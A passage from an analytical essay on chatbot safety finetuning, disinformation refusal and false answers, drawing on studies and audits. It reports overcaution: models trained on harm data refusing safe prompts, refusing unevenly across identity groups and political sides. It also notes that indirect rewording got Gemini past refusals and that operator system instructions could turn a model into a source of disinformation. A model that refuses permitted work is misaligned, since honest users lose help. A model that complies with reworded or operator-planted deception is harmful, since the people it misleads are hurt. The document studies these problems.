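When developers don't give crowdworkers a list of harms, the crowdworkers' choices define harm. Bai and colleagues deliberately left harm undefined when they collected Anthropic's comparisons. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the resulting dataset, which other developers have used to train more than 200 models. They grouped the prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harm and found ten main topics: racist language, offensive language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs, and irrelevant prompts. The list includes privacy but not false information or disinformation.

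The instructions also told crowdworkers to consider factual accuracy when comparing responses for helpfulness, but only harm when comparing them for harmlessness. In a harmlessness comparison, a response to the burglary request that falsely claimed nobody can get past an alarm would therefore be preferred to one that gave correct instructions.

Chehbouni and colleagues then read about 4,200 of the conversations that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful. The model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request in only 11.8% of them. In 44.5%, it failed to perform the task, for example by repeating the question, producing nonsense or not understanding. The remaining 43.7% contained harmful content and were chosen only because the alternative was worse. The researchers labelled the conversations themselves, with one reader for each, so the exact shares are uncertain.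 Still, acceptable responses would remain a minority even if the readers had missed as many as they found.

To see what models learn from such data, the team trained three small, older models on it with DPO. After training on the helpfulness comparisons alone, GPT-2 large refused 0.08% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. After training on the full dataset, it refused 61% of them, but also 34% of the safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, sometimes because the model claimed not to understand the question.

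The model also refused safe prompts unevenly across groups, rejecting 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Identity terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harm data, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpfulness data. When the team removed every example with an identity term, the model refused fewer safe prompts for almost every term, so it had apparently learned to treat some groups' names as a sign of harm.

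### Disinformation about elections

Disinformation on request is the kind of falsehood that refusal could in principle stop, because the request can show what the user wants. Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, using 2,200 prompts they wrote for an imaginary campaign in the United Kingdom. Half of the prompts were about voting, with claims such as a changed election date, and half were about members of parliament (MPs), with claims such as the misuse of campaign funds. Both sets included requests for news articles, social media profiles, posts and replies, which together would make a false story look popular.

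The researchers gave the prompts to 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024 and used one of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to label the responses. Explicit refusals made up 12.4% of responses in the set about MPs and 6.8% in the set about voting. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of the prompts in either set. Many other responses were incoherent or more neutral than the prompt asked for, but the five oldest models produced 83.5% of these, which probably reflects poor ability more than caution.

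The low refusal rates make the models look somewhat worse than they were. Of the 2,200 prompts, 200 ask only for the profile of a left-wing or right-wing resident of some town and contain no claim. Another 250 state that an MP has approved a nuclear power station, which is an ordinary political decision. A model could reasonably comply with these 450 prompts, about a fifth of the total, if it received them one at a time. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of the content looks innocuous.

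Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro also refused more often when the prompt asked for a right-wing voice rather than a left-wing one, and when the MP was a woman or belonged to the Labour Party. Llama 2 and Gemma refused some of 50 harmless questions about elections as well. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused malicious prompts without refusing any of the harmless ones, so a model can refuse disinformation without also refusing harmless questions, although Williams and colleagues describe refusing both as a general pattern among the models that refused.

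The campaign's text was hard to tell from human writing. In three experiments with 2,340 participants in total, people saw texts by one model mixed with texts by humans and judged which were which. For nine of the 13 models, participants took the model's texts for human writing more than half the time on average. Llama 3 had the highest share, 62%. The experiments did not test whether participants believed the texts. On belief, Williams and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 697 people recognised false tweets slightly less often when GPT-3 had written them (a score of 0.89) than when humans had (0.92).

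### Disinformation about health

Tests of more recent chatbots show that refusal can work much better than this, though not everywhere. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2023 test on six public chatbots in November 2025. The 90 prompts, 30 direct and 60 indirect, sought false content on six topics, such as the claims that vaccines cause autism and that alkaline diets cure cancer. Two reviewers counted a response as disinformation if it presented a false health claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer.

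| Chatbot (model) | Disinformation after 30 direct requests | Disinformation after 60 indirect requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 46 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 52 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 35 |

ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation. ChatGPT had done far worse in an early test cited by Williams and colleagues, writing content for 98 of 100 false narratives. The new result is strong evidence that a developer can prevent most simple attempts to elicit disinformation on familiar topics. But 90 prompts without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. The test also included no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether either chatbot refuses too much.

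Gemini refused every direct request but complied with nearly every indirect one, so its safeguards seem to have responded more to wording than to substance. Testing it only with direct requests would have made it look as safe as ChatGPT.

Finetuning alone probably doesn't explain the differences between chatbots. In 2023, ChatGPT and Copilot both ran on GPT-4, yet Copilot rejected every direct request and ChatGPT didn't. By late 2025 the reverse was true, although they ran on closely related models. Microsoft and OpenAI each add their own filters and instructions, which they can change without changing the model's weights.

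The user's persistence matters too. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports tests that ran over four consecutive rounds of attempts. GPT-4o in Copilot rejected only 15 of 50 requests for medical disinformation, while DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 produced nearly everything the testers wanted. Modi and colleagues made each request once, in a new conversation, so their figures may underestimate what a determined user could get.

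All of these tests put the deceiver in the position of an ordinary user. Someone who builds a chatbot on a general-purpose model has more control. In a 2025 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Modi and several of the same colleagues examined whether such a person could turn the model into a source of health disinformation through system instructions, the standing directions that an operator gives a model before any conversation. People using the chatbot would ask honest questions and get deliberately false answers. The 2026 test used public chatbots with their default settings, so even a perfect score would not show that a model is safe from this kind of misuse.

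### Why refusal covers only part of the problem

To refuse only disinformation, a model has to distinguish true claims from false ones. It can identify the claim that vaccines cause autism as false because its training data included the evidence, but that data usually won't cover whether a particular MP came under investigation last week. A reporter who wants help with the opening of a true story may send the same prompt as someone who made the story up. Refusal training doesn't supply the missing facts, so the model can only refuse both requests, help with both or look up the facts.

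Even when a claim is plainly false, the same text can be fiction, advocacy or fraud. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a request for an email in the voice of a famous journalist could come from a comedian or a scammer. AILuminate's rules let characters in a story say things that a chatbot must not say to a user directly. This exception allows a model to write a convincing liar or a historical demagogue, but someone may later post the character's speech without the story around it.

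A simple calculation shows what a developer has to decide. Let $q$ be the probability that the person behind a given prompt will use the text to deceive. Let $H$ be the harm that a refusal would then prevent, and $B$ the benefit that an honest user would lose. Refusing is worthwhile when

$$qH>(1-q)B,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{B}{B+H}$$

If the harm is 20 times the benefit, the model should refuse whenever $q$ exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Suppose ten people send the same prompt and three are frauds. Then $q$ is 30%, so the model should refuse by this rule, but seven honest people get nothing. Better training can help the model estimate $q$ from the rest of the conversation, but it can't help the model distinguish between people whose conversations are identical and who differ only in what they do afterwards.

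$H$ is uncertain because it includes only the harm that the refusal prevents. If the deceiver can get an equally good article from another model, $H$ is close to zero however harmful the article is. Williams and colleagues note that many disinformation operations may prefer to run models on their own computers, where no company can filter the requests.

An operation can also consist largely of individually harmless pieces. A profile of a right-wing small-town resident is a normal request, and so is a reply that agrees with a post. The deception comes from using hundreds of them together. A company could notice this by watching for accounts that make many such requests, but a model that judges each request separately could not.

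### The case for and against stricter refusal

The main argument for stricter refusal is that language models could greatly reduce the labour that disinformation requires. Williams and colleagues describe the Russian operation around the 2016 American election, in which about 400 people published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. A language model could do most of the writing and adapt it to local places and people, which foreign operations have found hard. Even imperfect refusal can interfere with this because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model that often refuses is of little use for producing content at scale.

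The results for ChatGPT and Claude show that chatbots can be much stricter than most were in 2025. Honest users would also lose very little if chatbots refused some requests. For example, few people have a good reason to want a realistic news report with the wrong election date.

Opponents can reply that nobody has shown how much harm such refusals prevent. Researchers still dispute whether the 2016 operation changed anything, despite its reach. An honest user may give up after a refusal, while deceivers can switch to a more compliant model. Weidinger and colleagues similarly worry that a simple remedy for true but dangerous information may amount to censorship or keep people from useful knowledge.

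Stricter refusal can also introduce political bias. Williams and colleagues found uneven refusals, and *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Haiku declined to give figures on public opinion of Kamala Harris but gave them for Donald Trump. The researchers suspect that safeguards against election misinformation caused such refusals, though they didn't test this. Whatever the cause, voters could reasonably object to a system that answers questions about only one candidate.

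The argument for strictness is strongest when a user wants a specific, checkable falsehood presented as fact, such as a wrong election date or a fake cure for cancer. Instead of only refusing, the model can offer an accurate article, which would help an honest writer but be nearly useless for deception. The argument is much weaker for satire, one-sided essays and political opinion, where most of the people turned away would be legitimate writers. Even a model that strictly refuses to write anti-vaccine articles can still give a false answer to a parent who asks whether the vaccine is safe.

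## What has happened to false answers

How often chatbots give false answers and whether finetuning has changed that rate are separate questions. If a chatbot gets 30% of voters' questions wrong, the rate before finetuning could have been 60% or 20%, and the 30% alone can't show which. Let $F$ stand for the share of honest questions that a model answers falsely, with $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ again for the weights before and after finetuning. The effect of finetuning is then

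$$\Delta_F=F(\theta)-F(\theta_0)$$

A negative value means that finetuning reduced false answers. Testing a public chatbot gives only $F(\theta)$. Measuring $F(\theta_0)$ requires the pretrained version of the same model, which developers of leading models rarely release. Before-and-after comparisons therefore come from small open models or from the developers, and most rely on one test, TruthfulQA.

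### What TruthfulQA measures

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA in 2021. Its 817 questions, in 38 categories, are written so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a common misconception. One question is whether more people are alive today than have died in the past. According to a popular myth, the living outnumber the dead, and a model may repeat the myth if it appears often enough in the training data.

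In the original version, the model writes a short answer, and judges rate separately whether it is true and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect score for truth. Many researchers use a cheaper multiple-choice version, where a refusal counts as wrong if the model has to write out its choice. Finetuning that makes a model refuse more often can therefore raise its truth score in the original version and lower its accuracy in the multiple-choice version, even if the answers it does give stay the same.

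The test covers well-known misconceptions. It doesn't measure how often a model invents a reference, gets an obscure fact wrong or gives last year's deadline. The questions have also been public for five years, so newer models may have been trained on the answers.

### OpenAI's early comparisons

The first results were mostly encouraging. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from a supplied text. It made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, it gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

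OpenAI reported a similar pattern for GPT-4 in 2023. The pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and the large improvement came with preference training.

Both results show that finetuning can reduce false answers of this kind, but they don't show that safety finetuning caused the reduction, because OpenAI compared models before and after all their finetuning, and InstructGPT had no refusal training.

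### A loss on small open models

Li and colleagues' experiment comes closer to safety finetuning because harmlessness was half the aim of the Anthropic comparisons it used. They tested pretrained Llama-7B and three pretrained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model to reproduce the preferred responses, then applied either PPO or DPO. They measured five properties before and after.

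| Property | Test | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Choosing the right answer to TruthfulQA's questions | Down 25% |
| Moral judgement | Recognising that 983 described actions are wrong | Up 31% |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing with 1,152 prejudiced statements | Up 150% |
| Privacy | Revealing personal details supplied in the prompt | Up 12% |
| Toxicity | Continuing sentences likely to lead to offensive text | Almost none |

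These are relative changes, at least for moral judgement. The share of wrong actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to 38.3% and 40.3%, an average reduction of about 31%, or about 17 percentage points. The fall in truthfulness must also be relative, because the largest Pythia model started at about 38% and losing 25 percentage points would have left it at 13%, well below the score expected from guessing.

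An earlier version of the study lists the accuracy of individual models on TruthfulQA:

| Model | Before finetuning | Supervised finetuning | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 36.8% | 13.8% | 10.2% | 34.1% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 37.9% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 30.5% |

With 817 questions, chance accounts for a variation of only one or two points, so most of these falls are real. But the models had little truthfulness to lose. The questions typically had about five options, so guessing would score about 20%. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy $a$ and the guessing rate $c$ give the share that it knows:

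$$k=\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, $k$ is about 22% before finetuning, 5% after PPO and 13% after DPO. Even before finetuning, the model was mostly guessing or choosing the myth.

The smaller model's 10.2% after PPO is harder to interpret because it is far below chance. Finetuning may have made the model more likely to choose the myths, or the model may have stopped answering in the required form, which was to repeat one of the options. The earlier version of the study included three much smaller models that scored below 9% even before finetuning, and two of them scored exactly zero after supervised finetuning. A model that picked options at random would almost never get all 817 questions wrong. Li and colleagues later set a minimum of 1.4 billion parameters because smaller models didn't follow the answer formats consistently.

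Before finetuning, the four models in the later version repeated one of the options between 91.8% and 100% of the time. Li and colleagues don't report this rate for the finetuned models, although training on chat could easily have made them less likely to repeat an option word for word. Scoring can also be unclear, as in their own sample answer to a question about whether the living outnumber the dead, where the model gave the number of the correct option followed by the wording of a false one.

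A stronger tendency to say "yes" could explain part of the pattern across the other tests. In the moral test, "yes" was always the right answer to whether an action was wrong, while in the stereotype test it always meant agreeing with a prejudiced claim. A model that said "yes" more often would therefore seem better at moral judgement but less fair. After PPO, the largest Pythia model agreed with all the stereotypes, up from 37.5%, and missed 20.5% of the wrong actions, down from 37.8%. The explanation doesn't fit DPO as well, since in the earlier version that model agreed with more stereotypes but also missed more wrong actions. Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness data made the models more inclined to agree with users.

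Li and colleagues also estimated which training examples had caused the changes. An influence score approximates how much the loss on the test answers would rise if one training example were given slightly more weight. They divided every score by the size of the largest one, averaged the results and reversed the sign. The final value lies between −1 and 1, and a high value means that many examples pushed the model towards the observed change.

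The supervised step in the largest Pythia model had an average effect on truthfulness of only 0.021, and a few examples accounted for most of it. If that is right, a developer might avoid much of the loss by removing those examples. The estimate is rough because the researchers approximated full finetuning with a rank-4 correction and used influence scores instead of retraining the model.

The study is good evidence that general preference data doesn't automatically make a model more truthful. It is weaker evidence that such data makes models produce false statements, because an answer in the wrong form loses as many points as a false one. The models it tested were also much less capable than current chatbots.

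### A gain on the same test

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, got the opposite result. They took Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, finetuned them on ordinary conversations, and then trained an added layer with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons that covers honesty as well as helpfulness and harmlessness. The original layers stayed fixed, so the researchers could run the model with and without the added layer and mix the results:

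$$\hat\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})=\operatorname{softmax}\big[\lambda\, h_t^{\text{DPO}}+(1-\lambda)\,h_t^{\text{ref}}\big]$$

Here $h_t^{\text{DPO}}$ and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ are the scores that the two versions give to every next token, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Preference training has no effect at $\lambda=0$ and has its learned strength at $\lambda=1$. Setting $\lambda=2$ doubles the difference between the two versions' scores, which approximates retraining with half the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

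| Strength ($\lambda$) | Llama: TruthfulQA | Llama: GSM8K | Qwen: TruthfulQA | Qwen: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.29 | 57.01 | 56.37 | 82.22 |
| 0.5 | 54.83 | 60.05 | 57.26 | 77.75 |
| 1 | 56.90 | 60.65 | 58.44 | 72.71 |
| 1.5 | 59.98 | 57.92 | 59.59 | 68.99 |
| 2 | 61.07 | 54.74 | 61.05 | 65.50 |

Truthfulness rose with every increase in strength on both models. At the normal strength the gains were small, 2.6 points for Llama and 2.1 for Qwen, and either gain alone could be due to chance. The steady rise on both models makes chance a much less likely explanation.

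On school arithmetic (GSM8K), Qwen lost almost 10 points at normal strength and 17 at double strength. Llama gained more than 3 points at normal strength and fell below its starting score only at double strength. A developer could therefore have made Llama both more truthful and better at arithmetic.

Preference training seems to have made the models more likely to reject myths that they already had the knowledge to reject. Their gain in truthfulness didn't come from added knowledge, since Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than half a point and Qwen's fell from 71.39 to 69.31.

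Zhu and colleagues credit the honesty values in their training data, while Li and colleagues blame a lack of truth-related preferences in theirs. Together, these explanations suggest that the content of the preference data matters more than preference training itself, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from one of those differences, the starting point of the comparison. Zhu and colleagues start after supervised finetuning, while Li and colleagues start with the pretrained model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, supervised finetuning caused most of the 6.9-billion-parameter model's fall, lowering its score from 37.9% to 25.6%. If DPO then started from that supervised model, as is usual, it raised the score by about 5 points. So DPO may have helped in both experiments, and the loss may have come from teaching the models to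 imitate Anthropic's preferred responses, many of which earlier readers had found unhelpful or harmful.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of refusal training. To do that, a study would need to train a second model without the safety examples, as Bianchi and colleagues did, and count the false answers from each model. The count should separate refusals from errors and include questions whose correct answers aren't well-known corrections of common myths.

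### Errors in medical answers

False answers are still common in audits of public chatbots. A study in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, tested five chatbots with 50 questions each in February 2025. According to LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says*, experts found half of the answers "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. The share was highest for Grok (58%), ChatGPT (52%) and Meta AI (50%), so the other two averaged about 45%.

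The 50% of answers rated "problematic" includes incomplete answers as well as wrong ones, so it is not the rate at which typical patients get false answers. The researchers also wrote some questions to test the chatbots' weak points, such as "Which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy to treat cancer?", which assumes that some are. A patient who has read about vitamin C might well ask that, but most patients ask simpler questions. Several newer versions of the chatbots have also been released since.

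The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Some of the best-known medical myths are about vaccines and cancer, but those myths have also been corrected many times. The chatbots rarely refused to answer, LBC reports, so users had no obvious reason to distrust the wrong answers.

Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and colleagues gave ChatGPT more than 700 scientific claims and asked whether each was true or false, according to HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026). ChatGPT was right about 80% of the time. Because guessing would score 50%, the correction used above for TruthfulQA lowers this to 60%. The researchers also asked each question ten times in identical words, and for several claims ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times. A user who asks such a question only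 once can't see that ChatGPT might give the opposite answer on another try.

### Errors in election answers

The American midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several audits of chatbots, with headline rates ranging from 5% to almost 40%. Researchers sent voters' questions to seven chatbots for Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy, and NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) gives the results for October. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, tested four chatbots in the spring, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, and later eight models, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports a study by the Brennan Center for Justice,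 a law and policy institute.

| Study | Reported by | What an answer had to contain to count | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFPG, all questions | NPR | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| IFPG, all questions | NPR | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| IFPG, how to vote | NPR | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% |
| Brennan Center | Mundo Now | At least one factual error | 32.5% |
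| Forum AI, spring | The Straits Times | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, autumn | AFP | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |

Part of the gap may come from the length of the answers. If an answer makes $n$ separate claims and each is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If 1% of a chatbot's claims are wrong, an answer with 5 claims contains an error 5% of the time, and one with 50 claims does so 39% of the time. A chatbot could therefore have the same error rate per claim in both cases and still produce rates as far apart as IFPG's and Forum AI's. Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. That would be expected if they were also the longest, but the published accounts don't give the lengths.

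Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, with input from experts in foreign affairs and geopolitics. The model could flag trivial errors or miss serious ones, though IFPG's stricter category of "clear" errors should exclude most of the trivial ones.

Some errors could keep people from voting. Gemini 3.6 Flash told someone asking about voting in Pennsylvania that the deadline for requesting a postal ballot was election day, a week after the real deadline. Claude gave voters registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. In IFPG's data, 5.9% of answers contained an error that could lead a voter to miss a deadline, show up on the wrong day or skip a required step. This share is a better measure of harm than the share of answers with any error.

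On questions about how to vote, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If all seven chatbots gave the same number of answers, the other four gave such information about 7% of the time on average. Two of those four, AI Overviews and AI Mode, are part of Google's search engine, and a third, Perplexity, is built around web search. This suggests that looking up the answer helps, but IFPG didn't compare the same model with and without search.

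Anthropic objected that IFPG had collected part of its data through the developer API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar. Website users therefore probably face similar errors, but Claude's exact error rate is disputed.

In Modi and colleagues' November 2025 test of six public chatbots with default settings, by contrast, Claude gave no health disinformation in response to any of the 90 prompts. The two studies used different questions and probably different versions of Claude, so they don't show that strict refusal causes errors. But they suggest that a chatbot can resist ordinary users' requests for disinformation and still often give false answers to honest questions.

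A larger audit, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in English and Spanish. The audit comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. Each model answered 200 questions in each language. The questions covered ten states, with 15 per state that an ordinary voter might ask and 5 about past controversies or disputed claims. ISD (2026) describes the answers as often outdated, unclear or inaccurate, and notably worse in Spanish. Mundo Now puts the average difference between the languages at 16% for certain general questions.

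The language gap shows that a model sometimes gives a false answer even when it has the correct information or can find it. The election rules are the same whichever language the voter uses, so a model that answers a question about them correctly in English but wrongly in Spanish is not failing for lack of knowledge.

### Old myths and new facts

In these audits, chatbots do much better at rejecting established falsehoods than at giving correct details. The chatbots tested by the Brennan Center rejected conspiracy theories about elections even when the researchers insisted on them, yet about a third of the answers contained a factual error. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found the same contrast in a ten-week test that began in mid-July 2026.

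Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day and scored a sample of the answers by hand. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, such as those on voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots repeatedly gave outdated facts, presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and changed their answers from one day to the next.

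TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test, gives examples of outdated answers. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly asylum payment as £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 more than a year earlier. Several chatbots correctly said on some days that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, through the women's team, but said 2022 on others.

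Another error came from faulty reasoning with correct figures. Asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August and answered 12,210. That total included the arrivals on 1 August, so the answer was too high. Someone checking it would have found both figures in the official data and might have trusted the result.

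Full Fact's questions are too few to show how often chatbots in general give false answers, and the charity chose them partly because the answers matter to the public. They are useful because Full Fact asked them repeatedly. An audit that asks each question once can't distinguish a chatbot that is always wrong about a fact from one that is wrong every third day.

Chatbots have more trouble with very recent falsehoods than with old ones. In a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) counted 39 major errors over five months when its staff asked chatbots neutral questions about false claims then circulating. Some chatbots corrected themselves after fact checks appeared, but others still gave misinformation. AFP describes a similar case from late October. When NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, asked about a fabricated allegation against a Senate candidate, three AI tools from Google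 and Microsoft repeated it. When AFP asked again after the debunking had spread, the tools cited the fact-checkers.

The companies could hardly have retrained their models in so short a time. Both attributed the change to newer information reaching their systems, so the improvement came from what their chatbots found online. It is therefore risky to attribute a rise or fall in false answers to finetuning when a chatbot can search the web.

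The difference between old myths and new facts also limits what developers can learn from TruthfulQA. Its questions resemble the conspiracy theories that current chatbots already reject, so a model could score ten points higher on it and still give the wrong deadline for a postal ballot.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

A chatbot can also reduce false answers by saying it doesn't know, but the chatbots in the audits seldom did. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, tested models with more than 22,000 prompts about public services, such as how to apply for a benefit. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers were correct, but that the models rarely said they didn't know and often gave incomplete or wrong answers instead. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrongly told a parent that adding an ex-partner's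 name to a birth certificate required a court order, which could have led to needless trouble and expense.

Most audits count only errors. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, also counts abstentions, by marking each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. In September 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its small reasoning models:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
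|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, answered slightly more questions correctly than the newer one, but it also gave almost three times as many false answers. Artificial Analysis accounts for false answers in its AA-Omniscience test by subtracting wrong answers from right ones and scoring abstentions as zero. Applying this rule to these figures gives o4-mini a score of −51 and the newer model −4.

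SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so neither model would be wrong this often in ordinary use. The comparison is still the clearest published case of a large fall in false answers without a gain in knowledge. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the fall doesn't show that refusal training led the newer model to abstain.

### Change over time

Chatbots have probably become more accurate in the last two years, though the audits measure this poorly. Quartz's *AI chatbots are nowhere near ready for this year's elections* describes a study from early 2024 in which experts rated 51% of 130 answers to voting questions inaccurate. Llama 2 told Californians that they could vote by text message, which no American state allows. IFPG's figure for similar questions in 2026 was much lower, at 13.9%, but the earlier study had only 26 questions and its organisers said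 the sample wasn't representative. Forum AI's figure rose slightly within 2026, from nearly 36% to almost 40%, while the number of models it tested doubled.

Two sources that looked more directly for change found improvement. States United's *AI and Elections* concludes that ChatGPT and Google's AI now answer voters' questions more accurately, but still incompletely and inconsistently. Fewer than half of the nearly 1,000 answers it examined, from autumn 2025 and winter 2026, directed voters to their state's official election website. The second International AI Safety Report (February 2026), as quoted by Computer Weekly, also notes that models recall facts better than they did the year before, but that leading models still give "confident but incorrect answers at significant rates".

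Such a gain could have come from larger models, better pretraining data, web search, declining to answer more often, or finetuning on preferences that reward honesty. To find out how much safety finetuning contributed, a developer would have to test a current model on the same questions, with the same web access, after pretraining and again after each later stage of training.

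## Why safety finetuning leaves false answers in place

Few experiments isolate the effect of refusal training on false answers, so the case that it does little to reduce them rests mostly on an argument about how the training works. The argument has four premises:

1. An honest question carries no sign of harm that a refusal rule could detect.
2. A short round of finetuning changes what a model says more than what it knows.
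3. The training favours responses that people like, or that resemble chosen examples, whether or not they are true.
4. The tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing.

The premises are not equally strong, and some of them only describe how developers train models today.

### Uncertainty as the only cue

A question's wording does not indicate whether the model will answer it correctly. A patient who asks whether vitamin C can replace chemotherapy could get a true or a false answer to the same question, so the only useful cue for refusing is the model's own uncertainty.

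Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of a network, have found traces of such a cue. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

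They then used sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks that break a model's internal state down into a few active components from a large dictionary. Each component corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. For every component, the researchers recorded how often it was active at the last token of an entity's name and computed

$$s=f_{\text{known}}-f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f_{\text{known}}$ is the share of known entities on which the component was active and $f_{\text{unknown}}$ is the share of unknown ones. A component with a score near 1 is active for almost every known entity and almost no unknown ones, and a score near −1 means the reverse. The best components worked for all four types of entity. For example, one was active on the film title "12 Angry Men" and another on the invented title "20 Angry Men".

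These components influence whether a chat model abstains. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma 2 chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the "unknown" direction to its internal state, the model almost always said it couldn't answer. When they removed the direction from its weights, it abstained much less often than the unmodified model. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Since the autoencoders were built from the pretrained model, finetuning seems to have connected an existing signal to a new response, much as refusal training connects recognizing harm to refusing.

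*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar names suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it says it can't find a record of him. After the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

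Claude 3.5 Haiku uses different features to refuse harmful requests. For example, it refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular dangers feed into more general "harmful request" features, which trigger refusals. Training that strengthens this path doesn't teach the model to notice that it lacks an answer.

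The best objection to the first premise is that a pretrained model already has a cue that a name is unfamiliar, so teaching it to abstain might be about as easy as teaching it to refuse. Some developers do train models to abstain. Ferrando and colleagues cite Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which reports that training examples meant to discourage made-up answers improved the model's factuality scores.

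However, a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for known names were weakly active and suppressed the "can't answer" features. When they inhibited the known-name features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Vitamin C and chemotherapy are also familiar terms, so name recognition would probably do little to prevent a false answer to the patient.

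Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a more general sign of uncertainty in an earlier Gemma chat model. They excluded questions on which the model abstained and searched for components whose activity differed between right and wrong answers. The best one had an AUROC of 73.2%, which means that its activity could be used to tell a randomly chosen right answer from a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model that abstained whenever this signal was strong would avoid some errors, but it would still make others and would withhold some correct answers.

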